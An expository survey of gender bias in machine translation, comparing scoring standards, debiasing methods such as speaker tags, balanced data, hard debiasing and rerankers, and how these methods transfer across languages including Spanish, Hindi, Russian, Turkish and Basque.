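*Assumed Identities* provides a formula for comparing shares with a standard. If *p* is the proportion of masculine translations and *r* is the proportion the standard requires, the score is (*p* − *r*) / *r*. A score of zero means the translations match the standard, and a positive score means too many are masculine. Setting *r* = 0.5 tests for equal shares, and setting *r* = 0.6 tests for workforce shares when 60% of workers are men. If half the translations are masculine, the workforce score is (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.6 = −0.17.

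The table's last column uses Farkas and Németh's score, extended to mixed outputs by averaging the error points. A masculine translation gets 40 points and a feminine one 60, so an even split averages 50 and scores (50 − 40) / 40 = 0.25.

| Set of translations | Masculine | Feminine | Score against equal shares | Score against workforce shares | Farkas and Németh's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
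| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Workforce shares | 60 | 40 | +0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Majority rule | 100 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.67 | 0 |
| Neutral wording | 0 | 0 | no value | no value | no value |
| Both forms | 100 | 100 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.25 |

No row has a zero in all three columns. If the system may give only one translation per sentence, the targets require 50, 60, 100 and 0 masculine forms, and no set of translations can meet them all. Showing both forms satisfies equal shares if every version is counted, but not workforce shares or neutral wording. Farkas and Németh's two ideal translators also meet different targets. The random one copies the workforce exactly but gets 0.20 on the score that the other passes perfectly.

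The choice of country also matters, because Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries and a single system serves all of them. In a country where women were 55% of doctors, the majority rule would give 100 feminine translations of the same English sentences instead of 100 masculine ones.

For systems as lopsided as those tested so far, equal shares and workforce shares lead to the same conclusion. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that Google Translate into Greek scored +0.97 against equal shares and +0.72 against Greek labour statistics, while Claude 3.5, a 2024 LLM, scored +0.92 and +0.67. In the doctor example, going from 98 masculine translations to 60 would improve both scores, but going from 60 to 50 would improve the equal-shares score and worsen the workforce score. A developer can therefore postpone choosing between these two standards for a while, but the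 majority rule conflicts with both from the start, because for this occupation it penalises every step away from 100.

Meeting a share-based standard doesn't guarantee each user a correct translation either. If a woman who is a doctor is called *el doctor* in her profile, the translation is wrong, even if the totals over 100 sentences match the standard exactly.

### Where the yardsticks stop disagreeing

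The conflict arises when the source is ambiguous. Suppose the 100 sentences instead show the doctor's gender, as in "The doctor finished her shift", with "her" in 70 and "his" in 30. The correct output is 70 *la doctora* and 30 *el doctor*, whether men are 60% of the country's doctors or 5%. A system that produced 60 masculine translations would get at least 30 sentences wrong.

The researchers who propose the share-based standards don't apply them when the worker's gender is clear. Farkas and Németh left out Hungarian job titles that reveal it, such as *színésznő* ("actress"), and Prates and colleagues dropped pairs such as "waiter/waitress". Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues discarded every text that made the gender clear, and they treat the wrong gender in such a text simply as an error.

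Misgendering the speaker is an intermediate case. "I am tired" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but once the user indicates that she is a woman, the correct Italian translation is *Sono stanca*, and the proportion of masculine to feminine translations doesn't matter. The same applies to a non-binary friend whose preferred forms the system knows.

The two kinds of source sentence are not always easy to tell apart. The 2025 review notes that even WinoMT's sentences, which researchers treat as unambiguous, allow more than one reading. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" could refer to a patient. Most readers will take it to mean the doctor, and on that reading the Spanish translation should be *la doctora* for every developer and country. "The doctor will see you now" doesn't give the doctor's gender, so a developer has to decide what the translation should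 be before applying any debiasing method, and a decision based on one country's workforce may be wrong for another.

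## Does reducing one kind of bias reduce the others?

Different kinds of bias can have the same cause. If a general leaning towards masculine forms causes both a system's masculine default and its mistakes with "she", a method that weakens that leaning should reduce both. If each problem has its own cause, fixing one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### A model with two numbers

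Suppose a system has to choose between *la doctora* and *el doctor* for "the doctor". If p is the chance that it writes the feminine, the log-odds of the feminine are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and negative log-odds mean that the masculine is more likely. In the model they depend on two numbers:

- The prior, b, is the system's leaning for this occupation when the source has no gender cue.
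- The cue weight, w, raises the log-odds if the source says "she" and lowers them by the same amount if it says "he".

When the source contains "she", the chance of a feminine translation is 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w)), where b is the log-odds without a gender cue and w is the amount "she" adds. If b = −3 and w = 2, the log-odds are −1 and the chance is 27%, compared with 5% without a cue.

| Setting | Chance of *la doctora* if the source says "she" | Chance of *la doctora* with no cue |
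|---|---|---|
| Starting point: b = −3, w = 2 | 27% | 5% |
| Stronger cue: b = −3, w = 5 | 88% | 5% |
| Weaker prior: b = −1, w = 2 | 73% | 27% |
| No prior: b = 0, w = 2 | 88% | 50% |

Raising w, the weight on the gender cue, makes the model ignore fewer cues but doesn't help with ambiguous sentences, where the masculine default and stereotyping are clearest. Moving b, the prior, towards zero helps in both cases. With no prior, the result is the same 88% as with the stronger cue when the source indicates the gender, and an even split when it doesn't.

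Each occupation has its own b. A masculine default means that most of the b's are negative, while stereotyping means that they differ between occupations. If "nurse" has b = 1, a method that adds 2 to every b brings "doctor" to −1 and "nurse" to 3, so they are still 4 apart. The chance that a nurse referred to as "he" is translated as feminine rises from 27% to 73%. Small LLMs have shown a milder trade-off of this kind. In English-to-Italian tests by Manna and colleagues, instruction training raised accuracy for women from 23.3% to 52.0% but lowered it for men from 80.8% to 72.9%.

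In this model, a test of finished translations can miss the difference between a stronger cue and a weaker prior. A system that always outputs the more probable form will write *la doctora* for "she" after either change, since its probability is 73% or 88%. Without a cue, the system will still always write *el doctor*, since the probability of *la doctora* is only 27% or 5%. To see whether the prior has moved, researchers have to look at the probabilities or sample many translations of the same sentence.

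### Supplying a gender that the text lacks

Some methods leave b and w unchanged and add a new cue. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) added speaker tags. For each of ten language pairs, all from English, they trained one system on plain European Parliament speeches and another on the same speeches with the speaker's gender before every English sentence, as in "FEMALE Madam President". They then compared the systems' BLEU scores on 2,000 test sentences.

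Tagging sentences with the speaker's gender raised BLEU most for French, from 37.82 to 39.26. Italian rose by 0.29, and Portuguese and Greek by less. Spanish, which marks a speaker's gender much as Italian does, fell by 0.19, while Danish rose by 0.31 even though it has no agreement with the speaker's gender. In French first-person sentences, women's scores rose by 1.25 points and men's by 0.66, which fits the idea that the tag helps most where the system would otherwise have chosen the wrong gender. For a woman who said she was happy, the tagged system wrote *je suis heureuse*, where the untagged one wrote *heureux*. But BLEU doesn't measure gender agreement separately, and part of the gain came from different word choices. The tagged system still used masculine forms for some women.

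The speakers' genders came from data on members of the European Parliament, and most text has no such data. For speech translation, *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) describes how researchers looked up 2,294 TED speakers by hand, because a voice doesn't reliably show which gendered forms a person uses. Developers who know a speaker's gender can use it without retraining the model. In *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), adding a short phrase that gave the speaker's gender raised Google Translate's BLEU from 39.02 to 39.95 on women's speeches in the French test set built by Vanmassenhove and colleagues.

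Telling a translation system the speaker's gender, by whatever method, does not help it choose the right gender for anyone else. *Gender in Danger?* (2020) presents a test set made from TED talks that separates sentences such as "I am a good teacher", where only the speaker's identity determines the gender, from sentences where a pronoun, a name or a word like "mom" determines it. A speaker tag helps only with the first kind.

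In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) used a small set of made-up sentences to teach a translation system gender tags, then tagged the word for one person in each WinoMT sentence. WinoMT's first sentence is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where "she" is the developer and nothing shows the designer's gender. The standard score covers only the developer's gender, so a system that made both people feminine would pass. They also measured how much more often the other person took on the tagged gender than in the original system.

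| Training sentences | German: accuracy | German: rise for the other person | Spanish: accuracy | Spanish: rise for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, no tags | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| One person, with a tag and "his" or "her" | 81.7% | 26.6 points | 69.0% | 26.4 points |
| One person, with a tag only | 84.1% | 24.2 points | 70.9% | 13.2 points |
| Two people with different tags, in a sentence | 77.4% | 1.1 points | 80.6% | 0.3 points |
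| Two people with different tags, in a bare list | 80.6% | 2.0 points | 83.1% | 8.7 points |

Systems trained only on sentences with one tagged person tended to apply the tag to everyone in a sentence. They gave more developers the right gender, but also gave designers a gender that the source doesn't specify. Training on full sentences with two differently tagged people nearly removed this side effect, but lowered German accuracy somewhat. The side effect therefore came from the training examples and is not a necessary result of tagging words.

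Even the well-behaved version does not improve accuracy without its tags. When Saunders and colleagues left them off the test sentences, its accuracy was 57.5% in German and 47.9% in Spanish, slightly below the original system. It had learned to use the tags but had become no better at using pronouns such as "she". When a separate program worked out whom each pronoun referred to and added the tags, accuracy reached 79.9% and 77.7%. This helps when the translation system ignores a cue, but an ambiguous sentence gives the program no cue to work from, so the gender in the translation still depends on the system's prior.

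The side effect persists with LLMs. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) specified each person's gender in the prompt and achieved state-of-the-art gender control, but found "gender interference" when they set the genders of several people at once.

### Balancing the examples

Changing the training data should change the prior itself. Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, collected English-Spanish sentences from Wikipedia biographies, about 27,000 about women and 47,000 about men, and discarded sentences about men until the numbers were equal. They used the remaining 54,000 to fine-tune a system already trained on two million Europarl sentences. The version in the last row below continued training on Europarl and the biographies together. Its general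 translation quality also rose, from 26.87 to 28.68 BLEU.

| System | Masculine-feminine gap | Pro-stereotypical accuracy | Anti-stereotypical accuracy | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl only | 28.5 | 53.5% | 44.3% | 9.2 points |
| Europarl and biographies from the start | 27.9 | 56.2% | 39.0% | 17.2 points |
| Europarl first, then both | 18.2 | 66.3% | 44.5% | 21.8 points |

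The masculine-feminine gap shrank by about a third, while the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences more than doubled. Almost all of the improvement went to people in stereotypical jobs. The F1 score for women rose from 35.9 to 62.0 in stereotypical jobs but fell from 28.2 to 26.3 in anti-stereotypical ones. The method would look successful if judged only by the masculine-feminine gap.

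A likely reason is that balancing the total number of women and men does not balance the numbers in each job. If the women in the biographies are more often singers than engineers, the extra sentences raise b for "singer" and leave it unchanged for "engineer". The middle row of the table supports this, because the difference also widens when the biographies are in the training data from the start, without fine-tuning. Costa-jussà and de Jorge recognised the limitation and suggested swapping the genders in the data so that every job appears equally often with both.

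### Taking gender out of the words

Another way to get at the prior is to edit the lists of numbers by which a system represents words. If g is a direction of length one that separates words like "he" from words like "she", and v is the list for "nurse", then

v′ = v − (v · g) g

removes the part of v that lies along g. Afterwards "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he" in that direction. Researchers call this hard debiasing.

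In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024) tested hard debiasing and two related methods on OPUS-MT, a family of small open translation systems. Editing every word piece in the vocabulary garbled the translations, and editing only the occupations that the system stores as a single piece worked best. On anti-stereotypical sentences, the best settings raised accuracy from 57.7% to 61.9% in German, from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew and from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. Iluz and colleagues suggest that Russian gained so little because its system stores only 59% of the occupations whole, compared with 83% in German. Hard debiasing also leaves some stereotype information behind.

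Anti-stereotypical sentences, such as those about a male nurse, are a favourable test of debiasing because weakening a stereotype should only move their translations toward the correct gender. They can't show how debiasing affects sentences where the nurse is "she" or where the source doesn't mention the nurse's gender.

### When a system ought to be unsure

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the most effective hard-debiasing setup on ambiguous sentences as well. They translated WinoMT sentences in three versions, with "he", "she" and "they", into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. They treated the mechanic's gender as ambiguous in "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair".

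- *Following the cue.* When the pronoun settles the gender, the system should expect a translation with the right gender more than one with the wrong gender.
- *Ignoring irrelevant hints.* Its uncertainty should not depend on things like the occupation's stereotype or which person the sentence mentions last.
- *Doubt where the source is open.* It should be less certain about a sentence with "they" than about the same sentence with "he" or "she".

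Measuring these takes two ideas from information theory. The surprisal of an output is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare outputs have a high surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal over the outputs a system might produce, and it measures how uncertain the output is. A system that always writes the masculine has zero entropy in its choice of gender, while one that splits evenly between masculine and feminine has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two options.

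A whole sentence can vary in many ways besides gender, and two translations that differ by one word should not count as completely different. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore sampled 128 translations of each source sentence and defined the surprisal of a translation as the negative logarithm of its average similarity to the samples. If all 128 are identical, the similarity is 1 and the entropy is zero. This measure detects variation that checking only the noun would miss. For "the courier thanked", the Russian system always wrote a masculine noun but alternated between masculine and feminine verbs. The entropy of the noun's gender was 0.00, but the similarity-based entropy was 0.65.

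The scores for cues and for doubt have the same form. Relative surprisal is

(I_correct − I_incorrect) / ½(I_correct + I_incorrect),

where I is surprisal, and relative entropy is

(H_unambiguous − H_ambiguous) / ½(H_unambiguous + H_ambiguous),

where H is entropy. Both should be negative. For irrelevant hints, the researchers divided the entropy of each sentence by the average over its "he", "she" and "they" versions and checked whether the hints shifted the result.

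At its starting point, the two-number model fails the requirement that gender be less certain when the source gives no cue. Its gender entropy is 0.19 with no cue, which means the choice is nearly certain, and rises to 0.58 when the source says "she". The real Spanish system showed the same pattern for the mechanic, with an entropy of 0.74 for "they" and 1.64 for "she".

Hard debiasing had these effects on OPUS-MT:

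| Target language | Gender accuracy, clear sentences | Relative surprisal | Entropy, ambiguous sentences | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67.95% → 68.13% | −0.10 → −0.13 | 1.12 → 0.89 | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| French | 64.27% → 64.79% | −0.04 → −0.08 | 1.43 → 1.08 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| Ukrainian | 45.34% → 46.12% | −0.03 → −0.03 | 2.16 → 2.15 | −0.10 → −0.09 |
| Russian | 48.57% → 48.42% | 0.00 → −0.03 | 1.68 → 0.97 | −0.08 → 0.08 |

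General quality, measured by COMET, stayed almost the same. Accuracy also barely changed, as a difference of 0.18 points amounts to a few sentences. The effects of hints such as stereotypes mostly shrank, which is the clearest sign that the method did something useful.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that debiasing affects ambiguous and unambiguous sentences independently, but small changes in four languages can't establish that. Accuracy on unambiguous sentences and relative entropy on ambiguous ones both improved a little in Spanish and French, and both got worse in Russian. The two scores diverged only in Ukrainian, and only slightly. The results do show that a gain on unambiguous sentences is a poor guide to what happens on ambiguous ones. French gained 0.52 points in accuracy and its relative entropy fell by almost half, while Ukrainian gained more accuracy but its relative entropy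 didn't improve.

The entropy of the ambiguous sentences is the strongest evidence against the idea that editing word representations removes the prior. If the prior had moved towards zero, the sampled translations of these sentences should have become more varied, but in Spanish, French and Russian they became less varied. The French relative entropy improved only because the entropy of the clear sentences fell further, from 1.79 to 1.21. Some of the drop in variety may be harmless, since entropy also reflects wording unrelated to gender.

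The mechanic example shows that the method can help but can also overshoot. With "she" in the source, the feminine share of the Spanish samples rose from 43 to 55 out of 128, and with "they" all the samples stayed masculine. The prior may still have shifted, because a nudge of the same size would raise a 0.2% chance of the feminine only to 0.3%, and all 128 samples would then still be masculine about two times in three. In Ukrainian, the count for "she" rose from 72 to all 128, but the samples for "they" also went from all masculine to all feminine. The system had replaced one unjustified certainty with another, yet it would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of sentences with "she".

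### Do the problems share a cause?

A defender of general methods can reply that none of these interventions removed the real cause. Training text mentions more men than women, so systems learn to favor masculine forms. They then default to the masculine when a sentence leaves gender open, and sometimes ignore "she" when a sentence makes gender clear. On this view, a method that removed the learned preference would help everywhere, as in the "no prior" row of the two-number model.

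There is good evidence that translation models lean towards the masculine. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the gender cue in translation LLMs. Attention heads are components that draw information from other words while the model writes the next one. They ranked the heads by how strongly each responded to "he" or "she" while the model wrote the occupation, then switched off the top ones, using only sentences that the model had translated correctly. In TowerInstruct, a small model descended from Llama 2, switching off 4 of 1,024 heads turned 74.3% of the feminine Italian translations masculine, but only 9.5% of the masculine ones feminine. Switching off randomly chosen heads changed very little. So a feminine translation depends on the cue overriding a masculine default.

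The same experiment is also evidence against a single cause. If a few attention heads carry much of the gender cue, training can strengthen them without changing the model's preference for the masculine. This seems to have happened in TowerPlus, a newer translation model. It gave the Spanish occupation the correct gender for both "he" and "she" in 87.0% of sentence pairs, but it still chose the masculine for "they" 92.8% of the time, more often than the general model it came from. Manna and colleagues did not try to weaken the masculine preference itself, and they tested only related European languages.

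Comparisons between older systems show the same pattern. Among those that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested, the multilingual M2M100 had the highest accuracy in Spanish, 70.77%, but its relative entropy of 0.19 was about twice as bad as OPUS-MT's. Every Ukrainian system had an accuracy below 48%, but all of them met the requirement about doubt.

The objection is partly right. The masculine default and the errors with "she" share a cause, and weakening it could reduce both. But a system can use cues better without weakening that cause. The biographies also show that a system can lean less towards the masculine overall while stereotyping more strongly. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports similar side effects in LLMs outside translation, where reducing one kind of bias, such as racial or religious bias, sometimes reduced the others and sometimes made them worse.

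Some problems don't come from the common cause. A system with b = 0 and a large w still can't write *une buene amigue*, because the model has only two forms. Saunders and colleagues had to add sentences with invented neutral endings to the training set before their tags could produce any. Training on bare lists of two people, their best scheme for Spanish, then raised accuracy on neutral Spanish from 4.2% to 56.5%. In German the same lists reached only 19.4%, and the best result, 27.3%, came from the one-person sentences that had made the system apply the tag to everyone.

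## Does a method made for one language pair work for another?

A finished tool such as the Arabic rewriter works for only one language, but a procedure that people can easily repeat in each new language is still very useful. How much of a method they have to rebuild depends mostly on how the translation system must handle gender, which differs between language pairs.

### What the system has to do with gender

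A system translating from Turkish into English has to choose a pronoun, because Turkish *o* means both "he" and "she". Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021), in *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, put 1,617 job titles into sentences with *o* and ran them through four commercial systems in April 2021. Google Translate chose a feminine pronoun in 1.11% of cases, Amazon in 1.18%, Microsoft in 3.83% and SYSTRAN in 5.07%, although women made up 31.78% of the Turkish workforce. But only the pronoun's gender is ambiguous in such a sentence, so a tool can show both versions and let the user choose.

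The same remedy is harder to apply from English into Spanish. The system has to make the article, noun and adjective agree for each person, and every person of unspecified gender doubles the number of possible versions. "The professor helped the kid" has four Spanish translations with masculine and feminine forms, or nine if newer endings, as in *profesore* and *niñe*, are included. A sentence with *n* such people has 2^n or 3^n versions. Savoldi and colleagues cite work by Vanmassenhove and Monti in which realistic sentences could have more than ten versions, which is awkward to show on a screen.

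Italian and German both mark gender, so a system translating between them only has to preserve it. DeepL and Google Translate still turned the male *ballerino sexy* ("sexy dancer") into a woman, even though the speaker also said he had wanted to be a dancer since he was a *ragazzino* ("young boy"). Both systems translated *ragazzino* as the neutral *Kind* ("child"), while ChatGPT and Gemini Advanced wrote *Junge* ("boy"). DeepL and Google Translate may have translated through English, where "dancer" has no gender. Whatever the cause, offering both a masculine and a feminine version would be the wrong fix, because the feminine one would be an error.

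A system translating from Spanish into Basque has to drop the gender marking. *Ella es una buena amiga* ("She is a good friend") becomes *Lagun ona da*, which is correct Basque but doesn't show that the friend is a woman. A method that corrects masculine and feminine endings has no such endings to correct in the Basque output.

Some languages don't fit neatly into one of these cases. Hindi marks a person's gender on adjectives, as Spanish does, and also on many verbs, but its third-person pronouns have no gender, like those of Turkish. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021) adapts a Korean test by Cho and colleagues to Hindi. Native speakers removed words with gender associations from the translated occupation list, and polite, impolite and colloquial Hindi pronouns replaced the Korean ones.

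That test treats the Hindi source as ambiguous, but Hindi grammar often reveals gender, as in *merī dost* ("my female friend"). *Don't Overlook the Grammatical Gender* (2023) tested systems on such sentences. When a woman was speaking about a female friend, Google Translate made the friend feminine in 98.32% of cases, AWS in 4.39%, the research system IndicTrans in 1.59% and Microsoft in 1.03%. These systems are now old, but Google's result shows that a system could use the cue. Offering two versions for every Hindi pronoun would help with ambiguous sentences but give users an unnecessary choice in sentences like these.

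### Methods built around one grammar

In 2019 Escudé Font and Costa-jussà applied two techniques developed for English word representations, hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, to an English-Spanish system. GN-GloVe confines gender information to a few reserved positions in the list of numbers that represents a word. The system gained up to one BLEU point and handled gender better on made-up sentences about occupations, so by these measures a method made for English did work for Spanish.

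Savoldi and colleagues argued in a 2021 survey that grammatical gender languages need their own approach. Subtracting a gender component from the English word "doctor" loses nothing, because the word shouldn't have one. But Spanish *médica* refers to a woman, and the same subtraction pushes it towards *médico*. Spanish also assigns gender to objects (*la mesa*, "the table"), so a direction computed from Spanish words can mix the gender of people with a purely grammatical category. Using the method on Spanish therefore requires deciding which words to leave unchanged.

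The same difficulty arises in Hindi and Marathi, where some words have separate masculine and feminine forms. Kirtane and Anand (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, therefore collected both neutral and gendered occupation words before debiasing. Their techniques reduced bias in both languages, but they measured bias in the word representations, and reducing it there may not improve translations.

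Adding a phrase to the source sentence avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model. Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg designed their 2019 version of this method for translating English to Hebrew, where the form of "I love you" depends on the genders of the speaker and the listener. A woman says *ani ohevet otkha* to a man, and a man says *ani ohev otakh* to a woman. The researchers put a phrase such as "She said to them:" before the English sentence, translated the two together, and removed the translated phrase afterwards. Supplying the correct genders raised BLEU by up to 2.3 points on a test set with a female speaker.

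The trick also worked from English into French, though with a smaller gain. It requires a source language with a gendered word to put in the phrase and a target language that marks the gender of the speaker or listener. In Turkish, "she said" and "he said" are the same, so a user would have to write something like "the woman said". The phrase would not help when translating into Basque.

The Arabic rewriters required much more work. Habash and colleagues began in 2019 with first-person singular sentences. Their component takes the output of any English-Arabic system, identifies the speaker's grammatical gender and produces a version in the other gender. It raised BLEU by a relative 8% for feminine speakers and 5.3% for masculine ones. To train it, they needed a corpus of Arabic sentences with hand-written counterparts in the other gender.

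The group later added "you", which gives four combinations of speaker and listener gender, and the new corpus had more than six and a half times as many sentences. So even within Arabic, covering the listener as well as the speaker took a much larger hand-made corpus. A Hebrew or Spanish team could copy the design but could not use the Arabic sentences.

### One correction layer for three languages

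HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation) uses one design to correct translations from spoken English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Researchers led by Chandresh Kumar Maurya at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore announced it in September 2026.

"I went" is the same for every English speaker, but in Hindi a man says *gaya* and a woman says *gayi*, and translation systems often use the masculine verb for women. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), HGAST addresses this without retraining the translation system. It first detects the speaker's gender from the voice, then looks for the verb form that should agree with the speaker, uses a language model to make verified word substitutions, and checks that the meaning and grammar are intact.

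Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) gives accuracy for female speakers of up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi, but accuracy for women alone doesn't measure whether the tool introduces errors into men's sentences. The three languages are close relatives that all change verbs with the speaker's gender, so generalising across them is relatively easy. In Spanish, the speaker's gender doesn't change the verb *fui* ("I went") but does change the adjective in *estoy cansada* ("I am tired"), so a Spanish version would have to look for different words and use different substitutions.

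Only the voice analysis would carry over nearly unchanged, and it is the most questionable step. Conti, Fucci and colleagues warn in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that speech translation can misgender people through assumptions about their voices as well as through masculine defaults. Someone whose voice is classified as the wrong gender would get the wrong verb form in all three languages.

*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) traces the masculine bias to machine-translated training data. Its method uses an LLM to correct those translations to match the speaker's gender, then fine-tunes the speech system on them so that it chooses the gendered form directly from the audio. This avoids writing rules for each language, but developers need corrected data in every target language and access to the model.

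### When correct grammar removes "she"

Correcting the verb doesn't help if it agrees with something other than the person. In Hindi sentences about completed actions, the person acting often takes the marker *ne*, and the verb then agrees with the object (an ergative construction). Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, give the example "She completed the project", which can become *usne project poora kiya*. The verb is masculine because "project" is masculine in Hindi, and *usne* means either "he" or "she". The translation is fluent and grammatical, but the reader can't tell that the person is a woman.

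If a woman says "I completed the project", the same construction loses no gender information, since the English doesn't reveal her gender either. Savi and colleagues count gender as lost only when the English states it. In their benchmark, 15,750 of the 37,345 sentences contain a recoverable gender cue. The Indian system Sarvam preserved the gender in 15.99% of these, which fell to 14.63% when it was explicitly told to preserve gender.

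They then had GPT-4o-mini write five candidate translations of each sentence and tried two ways of choosing among them. The source-aware reranker ranks candidates higher if they avoid the construction with *ne*. The phenomenon-aware reranker first identifies the kind of gender cue in the English and allows added words such as *mahila* ("woman") or *purush* ("man"). The table gives the percentage of sentences with the right gender, and its last column gives the percentage of outputs that contain *ne*.

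| System | Gender stated directly | Cue comes later | WinoMT-type sentences | All 15,750 | Outputs with *ne* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 21.1 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 11.07 | 87.4 |
| With source-aware reranker | 59.4 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 30.17 | 75.9 |
| With phenomenon-aware reranker | 64.4 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 54.47 | 84.0 |

The scoring program checks for the same gender words that the phenomenon-aware reranker adds, so it may overrate that method. Savi and colleagues therefore relied mainly on two Hindi-fluent judges, who compared translations of 150 sentences without knowing which system wrote them. Adding gender words raised the share of translations that preserved gender from 10.3% to 81.3%, but lowered average fluency from 4.36 to 3.37 out of 5. The judges preferred the original in 42.3% of cases and the new version in 39.3%. Avoiding *ne* barely reduced fluency but improved gender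 preservation by only 8.3 percentage points.

Different constructions needed different treatment even within this one language pair. In a separate experiment, tailored instructions without added words raised accuracy to 100% on sentences with a later cue, but cut it from 40.2% to 23.7% on sentences that stated the gender directly.

The Hindi results also show why a method that works for Spanish can fail for Hindi. Saunders and Byrne's 2020 method lists the inflected variants of a translation and picks the one with the right gender. *Usne project poora kiya* has no grammatical variant that marks the subject as a woman, so a system would need a different sentence or an extra word. Spanish doesn't need the extra word, because *la doctora* already shows the doctor's gender.

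### Feminine forms in more pieces

Sometimes a system has trouble producing a feminine form even though the target language has a suitable one. Most systems split words by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pieces in the training text, so common words end up whole and rare ones stay in several pieces. If the Italian training text mentions male directors far more often than female ones, *direttore* might be one piece and *direttrice* three.

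In 2021, Gaido and colleagues compared five ways of splitting words in speech translation from English into Italian and French. Splitting words into single characters produced less gender bias than byte-pair encoding, but lower overall translation quality. The researchers proposed a combination that kept the advantages of both.

How a tokenizer splits a feminine noun also depends on how the language forms the feminine. Italian *amico* and *amica* ("friend") differ only in their last letter. French *étudiante* ("student") adds a letter to the masculine *étudiant*, so a tokenizer can split it into the whole masculine form and an extra piece.

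Splitting occupation names into subword tokens may also explain why hard debiasing helped so little in Russian. The Russian system that Iluz and colleagues tested kept fewer occupation names as single tokens than the German one did.

### Correct forms that speakers avoid

In Russian, a feminine job title can exist and still be the wrong choice. The feminine word for "doctor", *vrachikha*, is rude, according to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who cite a 2024 study by Komova. Russian speakers therefore use the masculine *vrach* even for a woman, often with a feminine verb, and sometimes keep the masculine throughout the sentence.

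A method that aims to produce a feminine noun whenever the English has "she" works for Spanish *doctora*, but in Russian it would reward a system for choosing an insulting word for the doctor. An automatic check that reads gender from the noun would also mark the masculine noun *vrach* as an error, even when the verb is feminine. Staliūnaitė and colleagues added labels to WinoMT for the professions affected. Russian translations of sentences with these nouns also showed significantly less gender variety, as one would expect if the masculine noun is the normal choice.

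In Turkish, *kardeş* means "sibling", and a speaker can add *kız* for a sister or *erkek* for a brother. When Ciora and colleagues translated "My sister is a soccer player" from English with Google Translate, the sister became a "female sibling", but in the same sentence about a brother, he became just a "sibling". Either translation is fine by itself, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

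The researchers tested 120 sentences about women and 120 about men, using four words for relatives or other people. The systems left out gender in 47.7% of translations about men and 25% of those about women. The 25% all came from sentences with *yeğen* ("niece" or "nephew"), where the systems never marked gender for women or men. With the other three words, they marked gender in every translation about a woman but left it out of about 30% of those about men. The linguist Friederike Braun described a similar habit among Turkish speakers in 2001.

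A developer could remove this asymmetry by marking men's gender as well, which preserves the English information but makes the Turkish wordier. Leaving both unmarked would be shorter but would lose the fact that the player is someone's sister. Savi and colleagues' goal of preserving gender would favour marking both, but they proposed it for Hindi, where a verb can often show gender without an added word. Ciora and colleagues doubt that bias-reduction techniques necessarily transfer between languages.

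### Why the Basque test starts from Basque

Bias tests can be as hard to transfer to another language as debiasing methods. WinoMT checks whether a system connects "he" or "she" with the right occupation, but Basque pronouns have no gender. A direct translation of WinoMT into Basque would lose this cue, making the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence identical.

For *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Amaia Murillo, Olatz Perez-de-Viñaspre and Naiara Perez built WinoMTeus, which reverses the task by starting with Basque sentences and measuring which gender a system supplies in Spanish or French. They first made a glossary of 78 occupations, since some jobs had no direct Basque equivalent. GPT-4o then translated WinoMT's English sentences, and the researchers corrected the results by hand and adapted details such as currencies and emergency numbers. Removing duplicates left 1,827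 sentences, less than half of WinoMT's 3,888.

Either gender is correct in these sentences, so accuracy is not a useful score. Murillo and colleagues compared the translations with July 2025 figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service. They calculated a correlation across occupations, which is 1 if a system's share of feminine translations rises in an exact straight line with women's share of the job, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

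| System | Correlation, Spanish | Correlation, French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB-200, an open translation model | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| Batua, a Basque translation service | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| Itzuli, the Basque Government's service | 0.284 | 0.258 |
| Elia, a Basque translation service | 0.246 | 0.243 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.191 | 0.166 |

All the systems, including GPT-5, favoured the masculine overall. Correlation can miss this, because a system that uses the feminine for 1% of mechanics and 10% of receptionists correctly uses it more often for receptionists but is still far too masculine. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are 2025 models, and their makers have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

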